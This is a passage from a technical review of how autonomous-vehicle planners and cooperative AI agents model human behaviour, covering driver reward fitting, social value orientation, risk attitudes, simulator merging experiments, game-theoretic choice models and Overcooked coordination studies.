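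The fit allowed for human error in optimising, but the agents optimised without error, as they did in the work of Sadigh and colleagues. Adding noise to the agents' choices would make their behaviour more varied, but an agent with almost no weight on collisions would still collide. The crashes also don't show that drivers fail to optimise, because a person who perfectly minimised a cost based on time-to-collision would have produced the same recordings and the same bad fit. Testing whether drivers optimise continuously would need experiments that record how they control the car, such as the simulator merges in the next section.

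### Personal weights and better features

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) keeps the weighted sum of features but changes most of the other modelling choices. It uses NGSIM, a set of camera recordings of American highways, and models each driver as choosing among about 30 smooth five-second paths by the Boltzmann rule. Each path ends in the driver's own lane or a neighbouring one.

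Their features included speed, comfort, the time gaps to the cars in front and behind, and the braking that a manoeuvre would force on others. They fixed the collision weight at a large penalty instead of learning it, because this made the model more accurate. The fixed penalty also rules out the careless drivers that Siebinga and colleagues' fits produced.

The researchers compared the predicted and actual positions of 100 vehicles after five seconds. The reward-based model had an average error of 2.07 metres with weights fitted to each driver and 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everybody. A pair of standard traffic formulas, for following other cars and changing lanes, had an average error of 4.50 metres. The comparison favoured the reward-based model because the researchers counted the closest of its three most probable paths but allowed the formulas only one prediction.

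The comparison between personal and shared weights uses the same measure for both, but its test data overlap with the data used for fitting. The researchers cut each vehicle's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second clips, then randomly chose 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. Fifty clips of that length can't fit into so short a recording without overlapping, so the personal model was fitted to parts of many test clips. Its measured advantage of 0.61 metres is therefore probably too large.

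The shared weights also depended more on the choice of features. Removing the feature for braking forced on others raised the shared model's error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, but raised the personal model's error only from 2.07 to 2.20 metres. Flexible weights can partly make up for a missing feature, which improves prediction but makes the weights harder to interpret.

These results show that a reward-based model can predict ordinary driving over a few seconds. They don't show which change mattered most, because the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Siebinga and colleagues used different features, horizons, choice rules, amounts of data per driver and roads.

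### Adding concern for the other driver

Personal weights still describe someone who cares only about their own journey, except where a feature such as forced braking says otherwise. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, enlarged the class with a single number from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs their own rewards against somebody else's. It is an angle φ, and in terms of costs the driver minimises

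cos φ × own cost + sin φ × other driver's cost

An angle of 0° describes a selfish driver, 45° describes one who weighs their own reward and the other driver's equally, and 90° describes a pure altruist. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

In the merging game, a selfish driver yields if the robot merges. A driver with an angle below about −9° holds speed, because doing so adds 8 units to its own cost but 49 to the robot's. If the driver commits first, a selfish driver holds speed, but a driver with an angle above about 27° yields, because yielding adds 2 units to its own cost and takes 4 off the robot's. As with courtesy, a planner that assumed all drivers were selfish would wrongly treat the non-selfish drivers' choices as poor optimisation.

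Schwarting and colleagues learned the drivers' basic rewards from NGSIM data and predicted 92 merges by solving for a Nash equilibrium. They measured squared position error relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles and plans around them.

| Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
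| Game with the angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in error, but only about 5 percentage points of that came from the game itself. The best version cut the error by 20% compared with the selfish game. That is a substantial gain for one extra parameter per driver, but that version could keep changing its estimate.

If the angle measured a lasting trait, a constant value should work nearly as well as one that varies. In the researchers' example, a driver appears selfish two seconds into the encounter, cooperative at five seconds when they drop back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car has merged. The driver may have become more generous for a few seconds, or may have only just noticed the merging car or decided that it would move over anyway. In the last two cases, the angle would reflect a change in the driver's information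 or in who leads.

A later NGSIM example has the same ambiguity. *SocialTraj* (2025) follows a driver who is going 16 metres per second and starts to move into a lane where another car is going 7. The driver's estimated angle is near zero at first. About a second later the driver brakes hard, which the paper describes as a partial shift towards cooperation. But if the slower car was in the way, a completely selfish driver would have braked too.

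*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further objections. First, a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about themselves or the other driver. Second, the model assumes drivers know where others are trying to go, which they usually can't see. Their altruism can realistically extend only to things they can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort.

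### Adding attitudes to risk

Two drivers with the same cost for every outcome may still choose differently when they don't know which outcome they will get. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, represented this by replacing the average cost with

J = (1/ρ) log E[exp(ρC)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and ρ measures the driver's attitude to risk. When ρ is positive, bad outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them, and when it is negative they get less. As ρ approaches zero, J becomes the ordinary average.

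Suppose a person drives the merging car in the merging game, and the other driver has a 95% chance of yielding. Merging costs 1 if the other driver yields and 50 otherwise, while waiting costs 5. The average cost of merging is 3.45, so a risk-neutral driver merges. With ρ at 0.1, J for merging is 21.4 and the driver waits. With ρ at −0.1, it is 1.5 and the driver merges even more readily than the neutral one. An observer who assumed risk neutrality might think the cautious driver disliked changing lanes.

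To estimate ρ, the researchers had people drive a simulated car with a keyboard and scored how aggressively they drove, based on behaviour such as speeding and weaving. They converted the score to ρ with a linear formula fitted to simulated drivers. A planner that wrongly assumed neutral drivers misjudged the closest distance between two cars by at most 0.0425 metres, or 10%. This small error is a difference between simulated trajectories, so it doesn't show that the risk term predicts real drivers better. The conversion also assumes that aggressive drivers like risk, though some may just be in more of a hurry.

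Prospect theory, from psychology, offers a richer description of human decisions, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and overweight rare events. But the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to calibrate such models from driving data, and that the models cover only single decisions.

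Risk sensitivity can be modeled as part of how drivers reach a decision, rather than in their cost function. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) models drivers as gathering evidence of danger until it reaches a threshold, then acting. More risk-sensitive drivers gather evidence faster and have lower thresholds. If one of them brakes early because they decided quickly, a planner could easily infer a strong dislike of being close to other cars instead.

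### Predicting cut-ins on the same motorways

In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) returned to highD with more features and an easier question, which was whether a driver beside a fairly tight gap in the next lane would move into it within three seconds. Drivers did so in about 21.5% of cases. Song fitted the rewards to the recordings and modeled drivers' choices with quantal response, in which drivers choose better options more often but not always.

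The most precise version was right in 51% of its cut-in predictions but caught only 24% of the cut-ins. A version that also used the previous half-second of driving caught 49%, with a precision of 42%. Random predictions would have a precision of about 21.5%, so the features carry information. The highest overall accuracy was 76.4%, lower than the 78.5% from always predicting that the driver stays, but Song had tuned the models to find the rarer event at the expense of accuracy. A planner using the second version would still miss about half the cut-ins, and more than half of its warnings would be false.

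The game contributed nothing to either result, because in both versions the reward for cutting in was the same whether or not the driver behind yielded. The predicted response therefore cancelled out of the calculation, leaving a Boltzmann model of one driver choosing alone.

The fitted weights are also weaker evidence of drivers' priorities than Song suggests. Song limited every weight to between −2 and 2, and in the simplest version the weights on safety when cutting in, and on comfort and efficiency when staying, all came out at exactly 2. Because 2 was the upper limit, the best-fitting weights may be much larger.

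## Pairs of drivers merging in a simulator

Motorway recordings show where cars went but not how drivers used the pedals, and researchers cannot control the positions from which each encounter starts. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink later had pairs of people merge with each other in a simulator and controlled how each encounter began (*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, 2023). They concluded that drivers do not continually optimise.

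### Two cars and one merge point

Eighteen people took part, in nine fixed pairs. Each sat at a screen that showed both cars from above. They could not see each other, and music in their headphones kept them from hearing each other, so they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. The cars started in tunnels on separate roads, at about 10 metres per second. The cars steered themselves, and the drivers took control of the pedals once both cars had left the tunnels, about 50 metres before the roads joined.

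The researchers asked the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and told them that neither had right of way. The steering wheel vibrated if a driver strayed too far from the initial speed, and after a collision the pair had to wait 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial. The researchers therefore knew each driver's desired speed, which they had to guess in the motorway study.

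The researchers varied the projected headway and the difference in the cars' initial speeds. Projected headway is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. It was never more than 4 metres, which is less than the length of a car, so the cars would always collide unless somebody acted. The difference in initial speed was either zero or 0.8 metres per second. Each pair drove eleven combinations of the two variables ten times each, for a total of 990 trials, 28 of which ended in a collision.

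### Who went first

Each extra metre of projected headway multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 3.2. At the same projected headway, a speed advantage of 0.8 metres per second divided those odds by about 15. A faster car that would reach the merge point at the same time as a slower one has to start further back, so its driver leaves the tunnel behind the other car.

In five of the eleven conditions, the same driver went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving, and a sixth condition had one exception. In all six, one driver had the projected lead and was no faster than the other. The outcome varied more in the other five, where the cars were evenly matched or speed and headway favoured different drivers. In the fitted model, the largest difference between pairs had the same effect as only about 1.2 metres of projected headway, so it could change who went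 first only when neither driver started with a clear advantage.

Siebinga and colleagues infer that modelling personal preferences helps predict who goes first in only a limited set of situations. This result is partly due to their choice of conditions, since they used a pilot study to find the starting positions where the advantage switches from one driver to the other, then mostly avoided them. Even so, estimates of courtesy or selfishness from real merges could be misleading, because a driver who lets another car in may simply have started behind it.

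The starting positions also helped the drivers settle who would go first, which the costs alone could not do in the earlier merging game. In most simulator trials without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they had control, so they had apparently agreed on the order without any signal.

When the drivers did not agree, they could crash even though both were trying to avoid it. In *Supplementary material to the paper "A model of dyadic merging interactions"*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) found that in 14 of the 28 collisions, both drivers had initially sped up or both had slowed down. In two others, the drivers started with compatible actions and then both switched at the same moment. Each of these drivers may have been responding sensibly to a wrong guess about the other, so the collisions are not evidence that the drivers optimised poorly.

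### Straight lines and sharp corners

The drivers' speeds are evidence against continual optimising. Many of the graphs of speed against time form triangles, whose straight sides show constant acceleration and whose sharp corners show sudden changes in it. Siebinga and colleagues call this intermittent piecewise-constant control and interpret it as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. On this view, a driver picks a plan, keeps to it until it no longer works, and then looks for another.

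A common driver model predicts a different shape. Suppose a driver minimises the sum over time of (v − v_d)² + a², where v is speed, v_d is desired speed and a is acceleration. With no other car in the way, a driver who starts D metres per second too slow should close the gap along a curve:

v_d − v = D × exp(−t)

If D is 2, the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared at first, 0.74 after one second and 0.27 after two. The drivers in the simulator instead tended to hold one acceleration and then change it abruptly.

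Adding noise to the optimiser does not produce this pattern either. If a driver made a new, slightly wrong choice at every moment, the speed trace would wobble around the curve. The researchers also reject the idea that drivers continually optimise to within some tolerance, but their argument here is weaker, because a driver who ignores small losses and reacts to large ones would also change plans only occasionally.

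### A driver who replans when the risk is too high

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, proposed an alternative in which a driver reconsiders only when a plan starts to look too dangerous. The version they fitted to the simulator data, described in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), works as follows:

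1. The driver plans to hold one acceleration for the next six seconds, choosing the value that minimises the cost above. This cost contains no term for collisions.
2. The driver watches the other car, perceiving its position and acceleration accurately but its speed with some error.
3. From the other car's acceleration over the past four seconds, the driver forms a belief about where it will be at each future moment. The belief is more spread out if the other car has behaved inconsistently.
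4. The driver compares this belief with their own plan. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap.
5. If the risk rises above an upper threshold, the driver looks for the cheapest acceleration that brings it well below a lower one. If it stays below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver replans to return to the desired speed.

Each driver has their own thresholds, which shift slightly with the cars' relative position and speed. The fitted upper thresholds lie between 0.49 and 0.74. Nobody would knowingly wait until a crash was 50% likely before braking or accelerating, so the values are best read as points on an arbitrary scale.

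A driver with a higher threshold waits longer, and the other driver often resolves the conflict first. Small differences in thresholds can also change which car merges first. In one early simulation, raising one driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 reversed the order, because one of that driver's attempts to replan by braking failed and the driver accelerated instead.

### How well the model matched people

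*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) simulated all nine pairs in the same 990 trials.

| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 990 trials | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Odds of going first, per extra metre of projected headway | × 3.2 | × 3.9 |
| Odds of going first, with a speed advantage of 0.8 m/s | ÷ 15 | ÷ 4 |

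The model had about as many collisions as the human drivers, 29 compared with 28, but the details differed more. Of the model's collisions, 25 began with both drivers taking the same action, compared with 14 of the human ones. Some of the model's drivers braked to a complete standstill, which no person did.

The supplementary material also reports R², the share of variation explained by a straight-line fit between the human and model results. It was 0.90 for each driver's average speed change when going first or second, 0.50 for the largest speed change in each condition, 0.36 for the time a pair took to get off a collision course, and 0.18 for the gap at the merge point. The model therefore captures which drivers change speed most to avoid a collision, but is poor at predicting how much room a particular pair will leave.

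The researchers set each driver's thresholds using only the first second after the tunnel, so the later behaviour is a fairer test than if they had fitted whole trials. But they tuned some other settings to the human data by hand and did not keep any drivers aside for testing. The model can only plan one constant acceleration at a time, so the straight lines do not count as a success. The researchers also did not fit an optimising model to the same trials, so the two models cannot be compared directly.

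In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) put two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same merge and asked them for a new plan once a second. Their speeds also tended to form straight segments, although they replanned at fixed intervals rather than when risk crossed a threshold. With the standard prompt, neither model reproduced the human effect of relative speed, so that effect is a more demanding test of a driver model than the shape of the speed trace.

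### Could the drivers still be optimising?

Siebinga and colleagues' evidence counts against the *continual* optimising that most planners assume. A defender of rationality could still reply that drivers optimise whenever they make a decision and then carry out the result. Siebinga and colleagues accept that drivers may partly optimise at those moments, and their own model minimises a cost function each time it replans.

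This reply is testable only if it predicts which acceleration a driver will choose at each decision. A researcher could estimate a driver's cost function from half of the starting conditions, then use it to predict the driver's choices in the other half. If drivers were settling for options that were merely good enough, their choices should depend on which acceptable option they considered first, and a driver who was already braking would tend to brake harder even when accelerating scored better on the cost function.

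Squared costs, a popular choice, produce smooth curves, but some other cost functions do not. A driver who wants to reach a certain speed as soon as possible, without exceeding a comfortable acceleration, should hold that acceleration and then abruptly stop accelerating. The straight lines are therefore stronger evidence against squared costs than against the idea that drivers optimise.

A more ambitious defence gives thinking a cost of its own. Let K be the cost of working out a new plan. A rational driver should then replan only when

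cost of the current plan − cost of the best new plan > K

This driver also sticks to a plan until it is no longer good enough. If K can take any value in any trial, the defence explains every possible result, much as some cost function can be found for almost any behaviour. With K fixed for each person, it makes predictions. Suppose the error in a plan grows steadily with time, and the resulting loss per second is s × t², where s measures how much errors matter. Replanning every T seconds then has an average cost per second of

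K/T + sT²/3

which is lowest when T³ = 3K/(2s). Making errors eight times as costly should halve the time between decisions. Doubling the cost of thinking, perhaps by giving the driver mental arithmetic to do, should lengthen it by about 26%.

If the researchers tripled only the collision penalty, a driver with a fixed risk threshold would replan at the same level of risk as before, while a driver who weighed the effort of thinking would replan sooner. Supporters of the threshold model could answer that the threshold depends on the penalty, but then they too would have to predict in advance how much it should change. The 2023 experiment used only one penalty and one task, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

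### Limits of the simulator

Drivers saw the simulation from above, which made speeds easier to judge than from a driver's seat. They controlled only the pedals, so they could not swerve or change lanes, and neither had priority under traffic rules. The participants were young, with an average age of 25.

Each driver merged with the same partner 110 times, so a pair could have learned its own habits about who goes first. Such habits can't fully explain the drivers' agreement, since all nine pairs settled on the same order in five conditions, but they may have made it quicker and more reliable than it would be between strangers.

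The simulated cars also slowed down without braking. Simulated resistance slowed them by 1 metre per second squared at 10 metres per second, and this changed little over the speeds people drove. A driver who lifted their foot off the accelerator would therefore have produced an almost straight line. Lifting the foot is still a single decision, but it doesn't necessarily mean the driver carefully chose how hard to brake.

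Siebinga and colleagues note that earlier research found similar blocks of constant control among truck drivers, which suggests the pattern is not limited to this simulator. In *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025), the threshold model also produced human-like headways and speeds in a more realistic highway merge.

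### What this means for a car planning a merge

Suppose a robot car starts to move over while a driver in the next lane is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. A model that assumes drivers optimise continually predicts that the driver will start braking at once, say at the same rate. If the driver doesn't reconsider for another 1.5 seconds, they will then be going 3 metres per second faster than predicted and will be 2.25 metres further forward, half the average gap in the experiment.

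A planner that updates ten times a second will soon detect that the driver has not braked. The error is most dangerous when the car has already committed to the gap.

Random noise in the driver model does not account for this error, because independent mistakes largely cancel out. With 20 steps a second and a typical independent error of 1 metre per second squared at each step, the predicted speed would be off by only about 0.27 metres per second after 1.5 seconds. A constant error of the same size would put it off by 1.5 metres per second.

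The planner may also misjudge how much influence it has. In the earlier example of a best response, the driver slowed by 0.75 metres per second for every 1 metre per second that the car slowed. A driver who is holding a plan does not respond to a small change, but may respond strongly to a slightly larger one. If the car edges over to test whether the driver will yield, the planner could conclude that the driver is unwilling when the movement was only too small to prompt a decision.

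Repeated observations make this mistake worse. Suppose each video frame is 10% more likely if the driver is stubborn than if they are obliging, and the car starts with equal odds for the two types. If it treats 40 frames of steady acceleration, covering two seconds, as 40 separate choices, it will calculate a 98% probability that the driver is stubborn. But the driver may have made only one choice and not reconsidered it, in which case the later frames add no evidence about the driver's aims and the probability should be about 52%.

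Some developers have started to test planners against drivers who keep to their plans. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses 500 merges and 500 intersection crossings with simulated drivers who keep their plans until risk crosses a threshold.

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested how people react to a planner that assumes continual best responses. They adapted the planner of Sadigh and colleagues to a virtual-reality simulator and had 20 people merge with it, without telling them that some of the cars were automated. Collisions occurred in 3% of these trials and in 1% of those between two people, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did spend significantly more time looking at the automated car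 than at a human-driven one, and they generally reported feeling safe less often after merging with it. Several described it as unpredictable or aggressive.

The problem may lie outside the driver model, since the researchers had to retune the planner's objectives for the new simulator, and some participants complained of abrupt speed changes and skidding. To test this, they would need to compare the planner with one that has the same objectives and controls but expects drivers to stick to their plans.

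## People playing games with known payoffs

When a driver does something odd in traffic, the driver may have optimised badly, or the researcher may have assumed the wrong cost function. Laboratory games make the cause easier to identify because the experimenter sets the payoffs and shows them to the players. A player who picks an option with a lower payoff is therefore more likely to have made a mistake. People do this often enough that Nash equilibrium predicts their choices poorly, and economists have developed several models that predict them better.

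### Limited thinking and noisy choices

Level-k reasoning limits how far players think about each other. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, often choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on:

a_k = argmin over a of E[C(a, b)], where b is the choice of a level-(k − 1) opponent

The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, gives players a less rigid picture of their opponents. A level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, and the expected share of level h is

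g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Here f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h! is the share of level-h players in the whole population, and τ is the average level.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, keeps the idea of equilibrium and gives up perfect optimising. Every player i follows the Boltzmann rule and expects the others to do so too:

P_i(a) = exp(−β E[C_i(a)]) / Σ exp(−β E[C_i(a′)])

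The average E depends on the other players' probabilities, and those depend on player i's, so the modeller has to solve for all of them together.

Suppose two people play the merging game for money, one as the robot and one as the driver. They choose at the same moment, and each loses the amount in the original table. If the driver chooses at random, merging costs the robot 25.5 on average and waiting costs 5, so a level-1 robot waits. If the robot chooses at random, holding speed costs the driver 5 on average and yielding costs 2, so a level-1 driver yields. The choices at higher levels follow from these level-1 choices.

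| Level | Robot | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | waits | yields |
| 2 | merges | holds speed |
| 3 | waits | yields |

Two level-2 players collide, although each chose correctly for the opponent they expected. Level-3 players make the same choice as level-1 players, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels without settling on an equilibrium.

The cognitive hierarchy model makes a different prediction for level 2. With τ at 1, a level-2 robot expects half its opponents to be at level 0 and half at level 1, so it expects a yield 75% of the time. Merging would then have an expected loss of 13.25, so the robot waits. The level-2 driver expects a merge 25% of the time and yields, so there is no collision.

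In the quantal response equilibrium with β at 0.5, the robot almost never merges, and the driver yields 27% of the time, only by mistake. When the robot leads, a driver with the same β yields 98% of the time, and the robot's better plan is to merge. The payoffs and the noise are the same in both versions, so changing the solution rule is enough to reverse the plan. With β at 1, there is also a quantal response equilibrium in which the robot merges 98% of the time.

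### 93,460 choices in 2,416 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared how well these models predict people, using 17 times as many games as the largest earlier collection. The researchers used software to generate 1,208 tables with two options per player and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Each table counted as two games, one from each player's side, for a total of 2,416 games. Every table had at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the researchers limited the number of tables in which a player has one option that is better whatever the opponent does.

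The 4,673 people who finished the experiment each played 20 games, making 93,460 choices in total. They faced a new opponent in every game and saw no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game they have never seen before.

Most of the models combined a level of reasoning with the Boltzmann rule. Some versions used a separate β for how players expected their opponents to behave, since people may think others are more or less careful than themselves. Most also allowed for risk aversion.

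Zhu and colleagues compared each model with a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. A model's completeness score is its improvement over random guessing, as a share of the network's improvement. They calculated the scores on games they had not used for fitting.

| Model | What varies from game to game | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
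| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise | nothing | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise and a belief about the opponent's noise | nothing | 86% |
| Level 1 with noise | noise | 91% |
| Level 2 with noise and a belief about the opponent's noise | both kinds of noise | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | depth of reasoning and both kinds of noise | 97% |

Nash equilibrium may be even less accurate than its score indicates. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) reported its average squared error as 0.1625, nearly twice the 0.0875 for random guessing. Nash equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same option, which produces large errors when people are divided.

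In the same version, quantal response equilibrium with fixed noise, beliefs about noise and dislike of risk scored 86%, matching the level-2 model with the same additions. Once a model allows for noisy choices, equilibrium and two steps of reasoning fit these data about equally well. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point, so nearly all the gain from flexible models came from the noise.

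People also seem to expect far more noise in others' choices than they show in their own. In the best level-2 model, the average β was 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from opponents. At those values, a player who chooses the better of two options 90% of the time would expect an opponent facing the same payoff difference to choose it only 56% of the time.

The researchers looked for features of the payoffs that predicted the estimated β, to find out why choices were noisier in some games than in others. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They chose less consistently when the solution needed more steps of reasoning or when an option's payoff depended heavily on the opponent. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that were complex by these measures (a correlation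 of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (0.24). The correlations are weak, but they suggest that some of the noise comes from the difficulty of finding the best response.

### One beta per person

A planner that estimates a single β for each person treats consistency as a fixed personal trait. If β also depends on the game, the estimate partly reflects the games in which the planner observed that person.

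Suppose that in the version of the merging game where the robot leads, a driver has a β of 0.5 in simple merges, and so yields 98% of the time, but a β of 0.2 in complicated ones, and so yields 83% of the time. A planner that learned β from simple merges would expect a loss of 1.9 from going first in a complicated merge. The true expected loss is 9.2, while the loss from waiting is only 5. If the planner learned from equal numbers of both kinds, it would estimate β at about 0.28 from the driver's overall yield rate of 91%. It would then wait every time, even in simple merges, where going first is better.

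The obvious remedy is to make β a function of the situation, but this is difficult. The features that Zhu and colleagues identified explained only a third of the variation in β between games, even though these were two-by-two games and the researchers knew every payoff. In traffic, the planner would have to estimate how hard a decision is for the driver from features such as the number of vehicles and the time available.

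The study compared games rather than people, so lasting personal differences may also exist. A fair test would estimate each person's β from half of their games, then check whether adding it to a model that already accounts for each game's difficulty improves predictions for the other half.

### Cooking with a partner

Mistakes matter most when the players want the same thing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this with two small games. In the competitive game, a machine that expects perfect play chooses a move that should earn it 3, and its opponent's mistake raises that to 7. In the cooperative game, the machine chooses a move that should earn both players 8, and its partner's mistake leaves them with 1.

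One experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks block each other unless they walk round a loop in the same direction.

The researchers trained some agents only with copies of themselves (self-play) and others in a small population of similar agents. They trained a third kind with a simple model that imitated human play, built from recordings of 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen.

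In simulation, Carroll and colleagues separated two causes of lost points. They trained a reference agent directly with the simulated person it would later meet. This pair scored lower than two self-play agents together because the simulated person played less well. A self-play agent paired with the same simulated person scored much lower still because it had wrong expectations about its partner.

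A planner that computed near-optimal joint plans for both cooks also did well with a copy of itself and badly with the simulated person, who moved more slowly than the plan required. A planner with an exact model of that person did much better, but one with a slightly wrong model could do much worse because the two cooks got stuck repeating the same moves. Both always chose their most probable action, so neither made a random move that could have freed them.

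Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with imitated humans scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Across all the kitchens, its lead over the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suggest that real people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do.

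Some of those habits were very rigid. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go in one direction, and kept bumping into anyone who went the other way until that person gave up. In another kitchen with two pots, the agent waited for soup from its usual pot while the human filled the other one.

Self-play agents also have trouble coordinating with one another. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compares how such agents score in *Overcooked* when they play with copies of themselves and when they play with agents trained the same way from a different random start.

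| Kitchen | With itself | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

The agents in each pair have the same reward, can see the whole kitchen and play well with a familiar partner, but they have no shared answer to questions such as which way to walk round the loop. In the terms of the merging game, each has learned one equilibrium and plays its own half of it. They are also not fully rational, since an agent that best-responded to what it saw would soon change direction.

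### Varied partners instead of human data

Models that imitate humans behave more erratically than self-play agents, so Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the imitators helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with 32 self-play partners that had started from different random settings. They also saved each partner before it had learned anything, about halfway through training and at the end. The different starts produced a range of conventions, to cover a planner's uncertainty about which equilibrium the partner will play. The saved versions also differed in skill, to cover uncertainty about how well the partner optimises.

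Training with partners of varied skill helped the agent a great deal. With a simulated human, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully skilled partners. With a partner that acted at random, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a changing series of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained on imitated humans (t = 7.8), and their lead over teams with a self-play agent was larger (t = 12.3). Participants received 10 cents per soup and earned an average bonus of $6.74, which equals about 3.4 soups a game across all partners.

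Human data may still be useful, because the imitation was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which the researchers set aside for testing. The study shows that a varied set of artificial partners can beat a poor model of people, but not how it would compare with a good one.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in Coordination Ring with four different agents. The average score with an expert human partner was 3.25. Only one agent scored higher, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

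More recent methods create variety in other ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* penalises practice partners for entering certain parts of the kitchen, so they have to find different ways of working. In a test with 40 people, its agent had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had predicted that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways to cooperate, and Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that even self-play produced better partners when training covered many kitchens. But agents trained this way could still form private conventions. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, agents trained by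 self-play across many layouts earned about half as much as agents trained with the new method when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar.

In Zhang and colleagues' human test, 73 people each played six short games in one of two kitchens, one game with each of six agents. The agent that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had not trained in either kitchen. The people also rated it the most adaptable.

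The agent seemed to estimate its partner's skill. With a well-trained artificial partner, it would put an onion in the nearest pot and leave the partner to finish the soup. With a less trained one, it tended to walk to a fuller pot and finish that soup itself. A planner that lowered its estimate of a driver's β would similarly stop relying on the driver to do their part.

The two 2026 studies did not test their methods against each other, and neither included an agent like Carroll and colleagues', which was trained with imitated humans. The games were also short, which limited how much partners could learn about one another. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games in a human study, partly to give agents more time to adapt.

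### Are the points what players want?

All these experiments assume that people want the points or the money. Most people probably do, but they may also want other things, and a model that leaves those out will classify choices made to get them as mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues' example shows how fairness could have this effect. If the opponent chooses C, option A pays the player 17 cents and the opponent 20, while option B pays the player 34 and the opponent 2. Someone who expects C and picks A doesn't maximise their own payoff, but they may think it is worth giving up 17 cents for the other person to get 18 more. A is the right choice for anyone with a social value orientation angle above about 43°, where 45° means weighing both people's payoffs equally.

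The noise estimates are consistent with this. In the 2024 version of the study, the payoff feature most strongly linked to noisier choices was the difference between the most the player could earn and the most the opponent could. Zhu and colleagues treat this difference as a source of complexity, because it may be harder to take the view of somebody in a very different position. The link could equally mean that people care about the inequality. An experimenter could test this by repeating the games with a computer opponent whose payoffs go to nobody, which should remove the noise due to concern for the other player but leave the noise due to difficulty.

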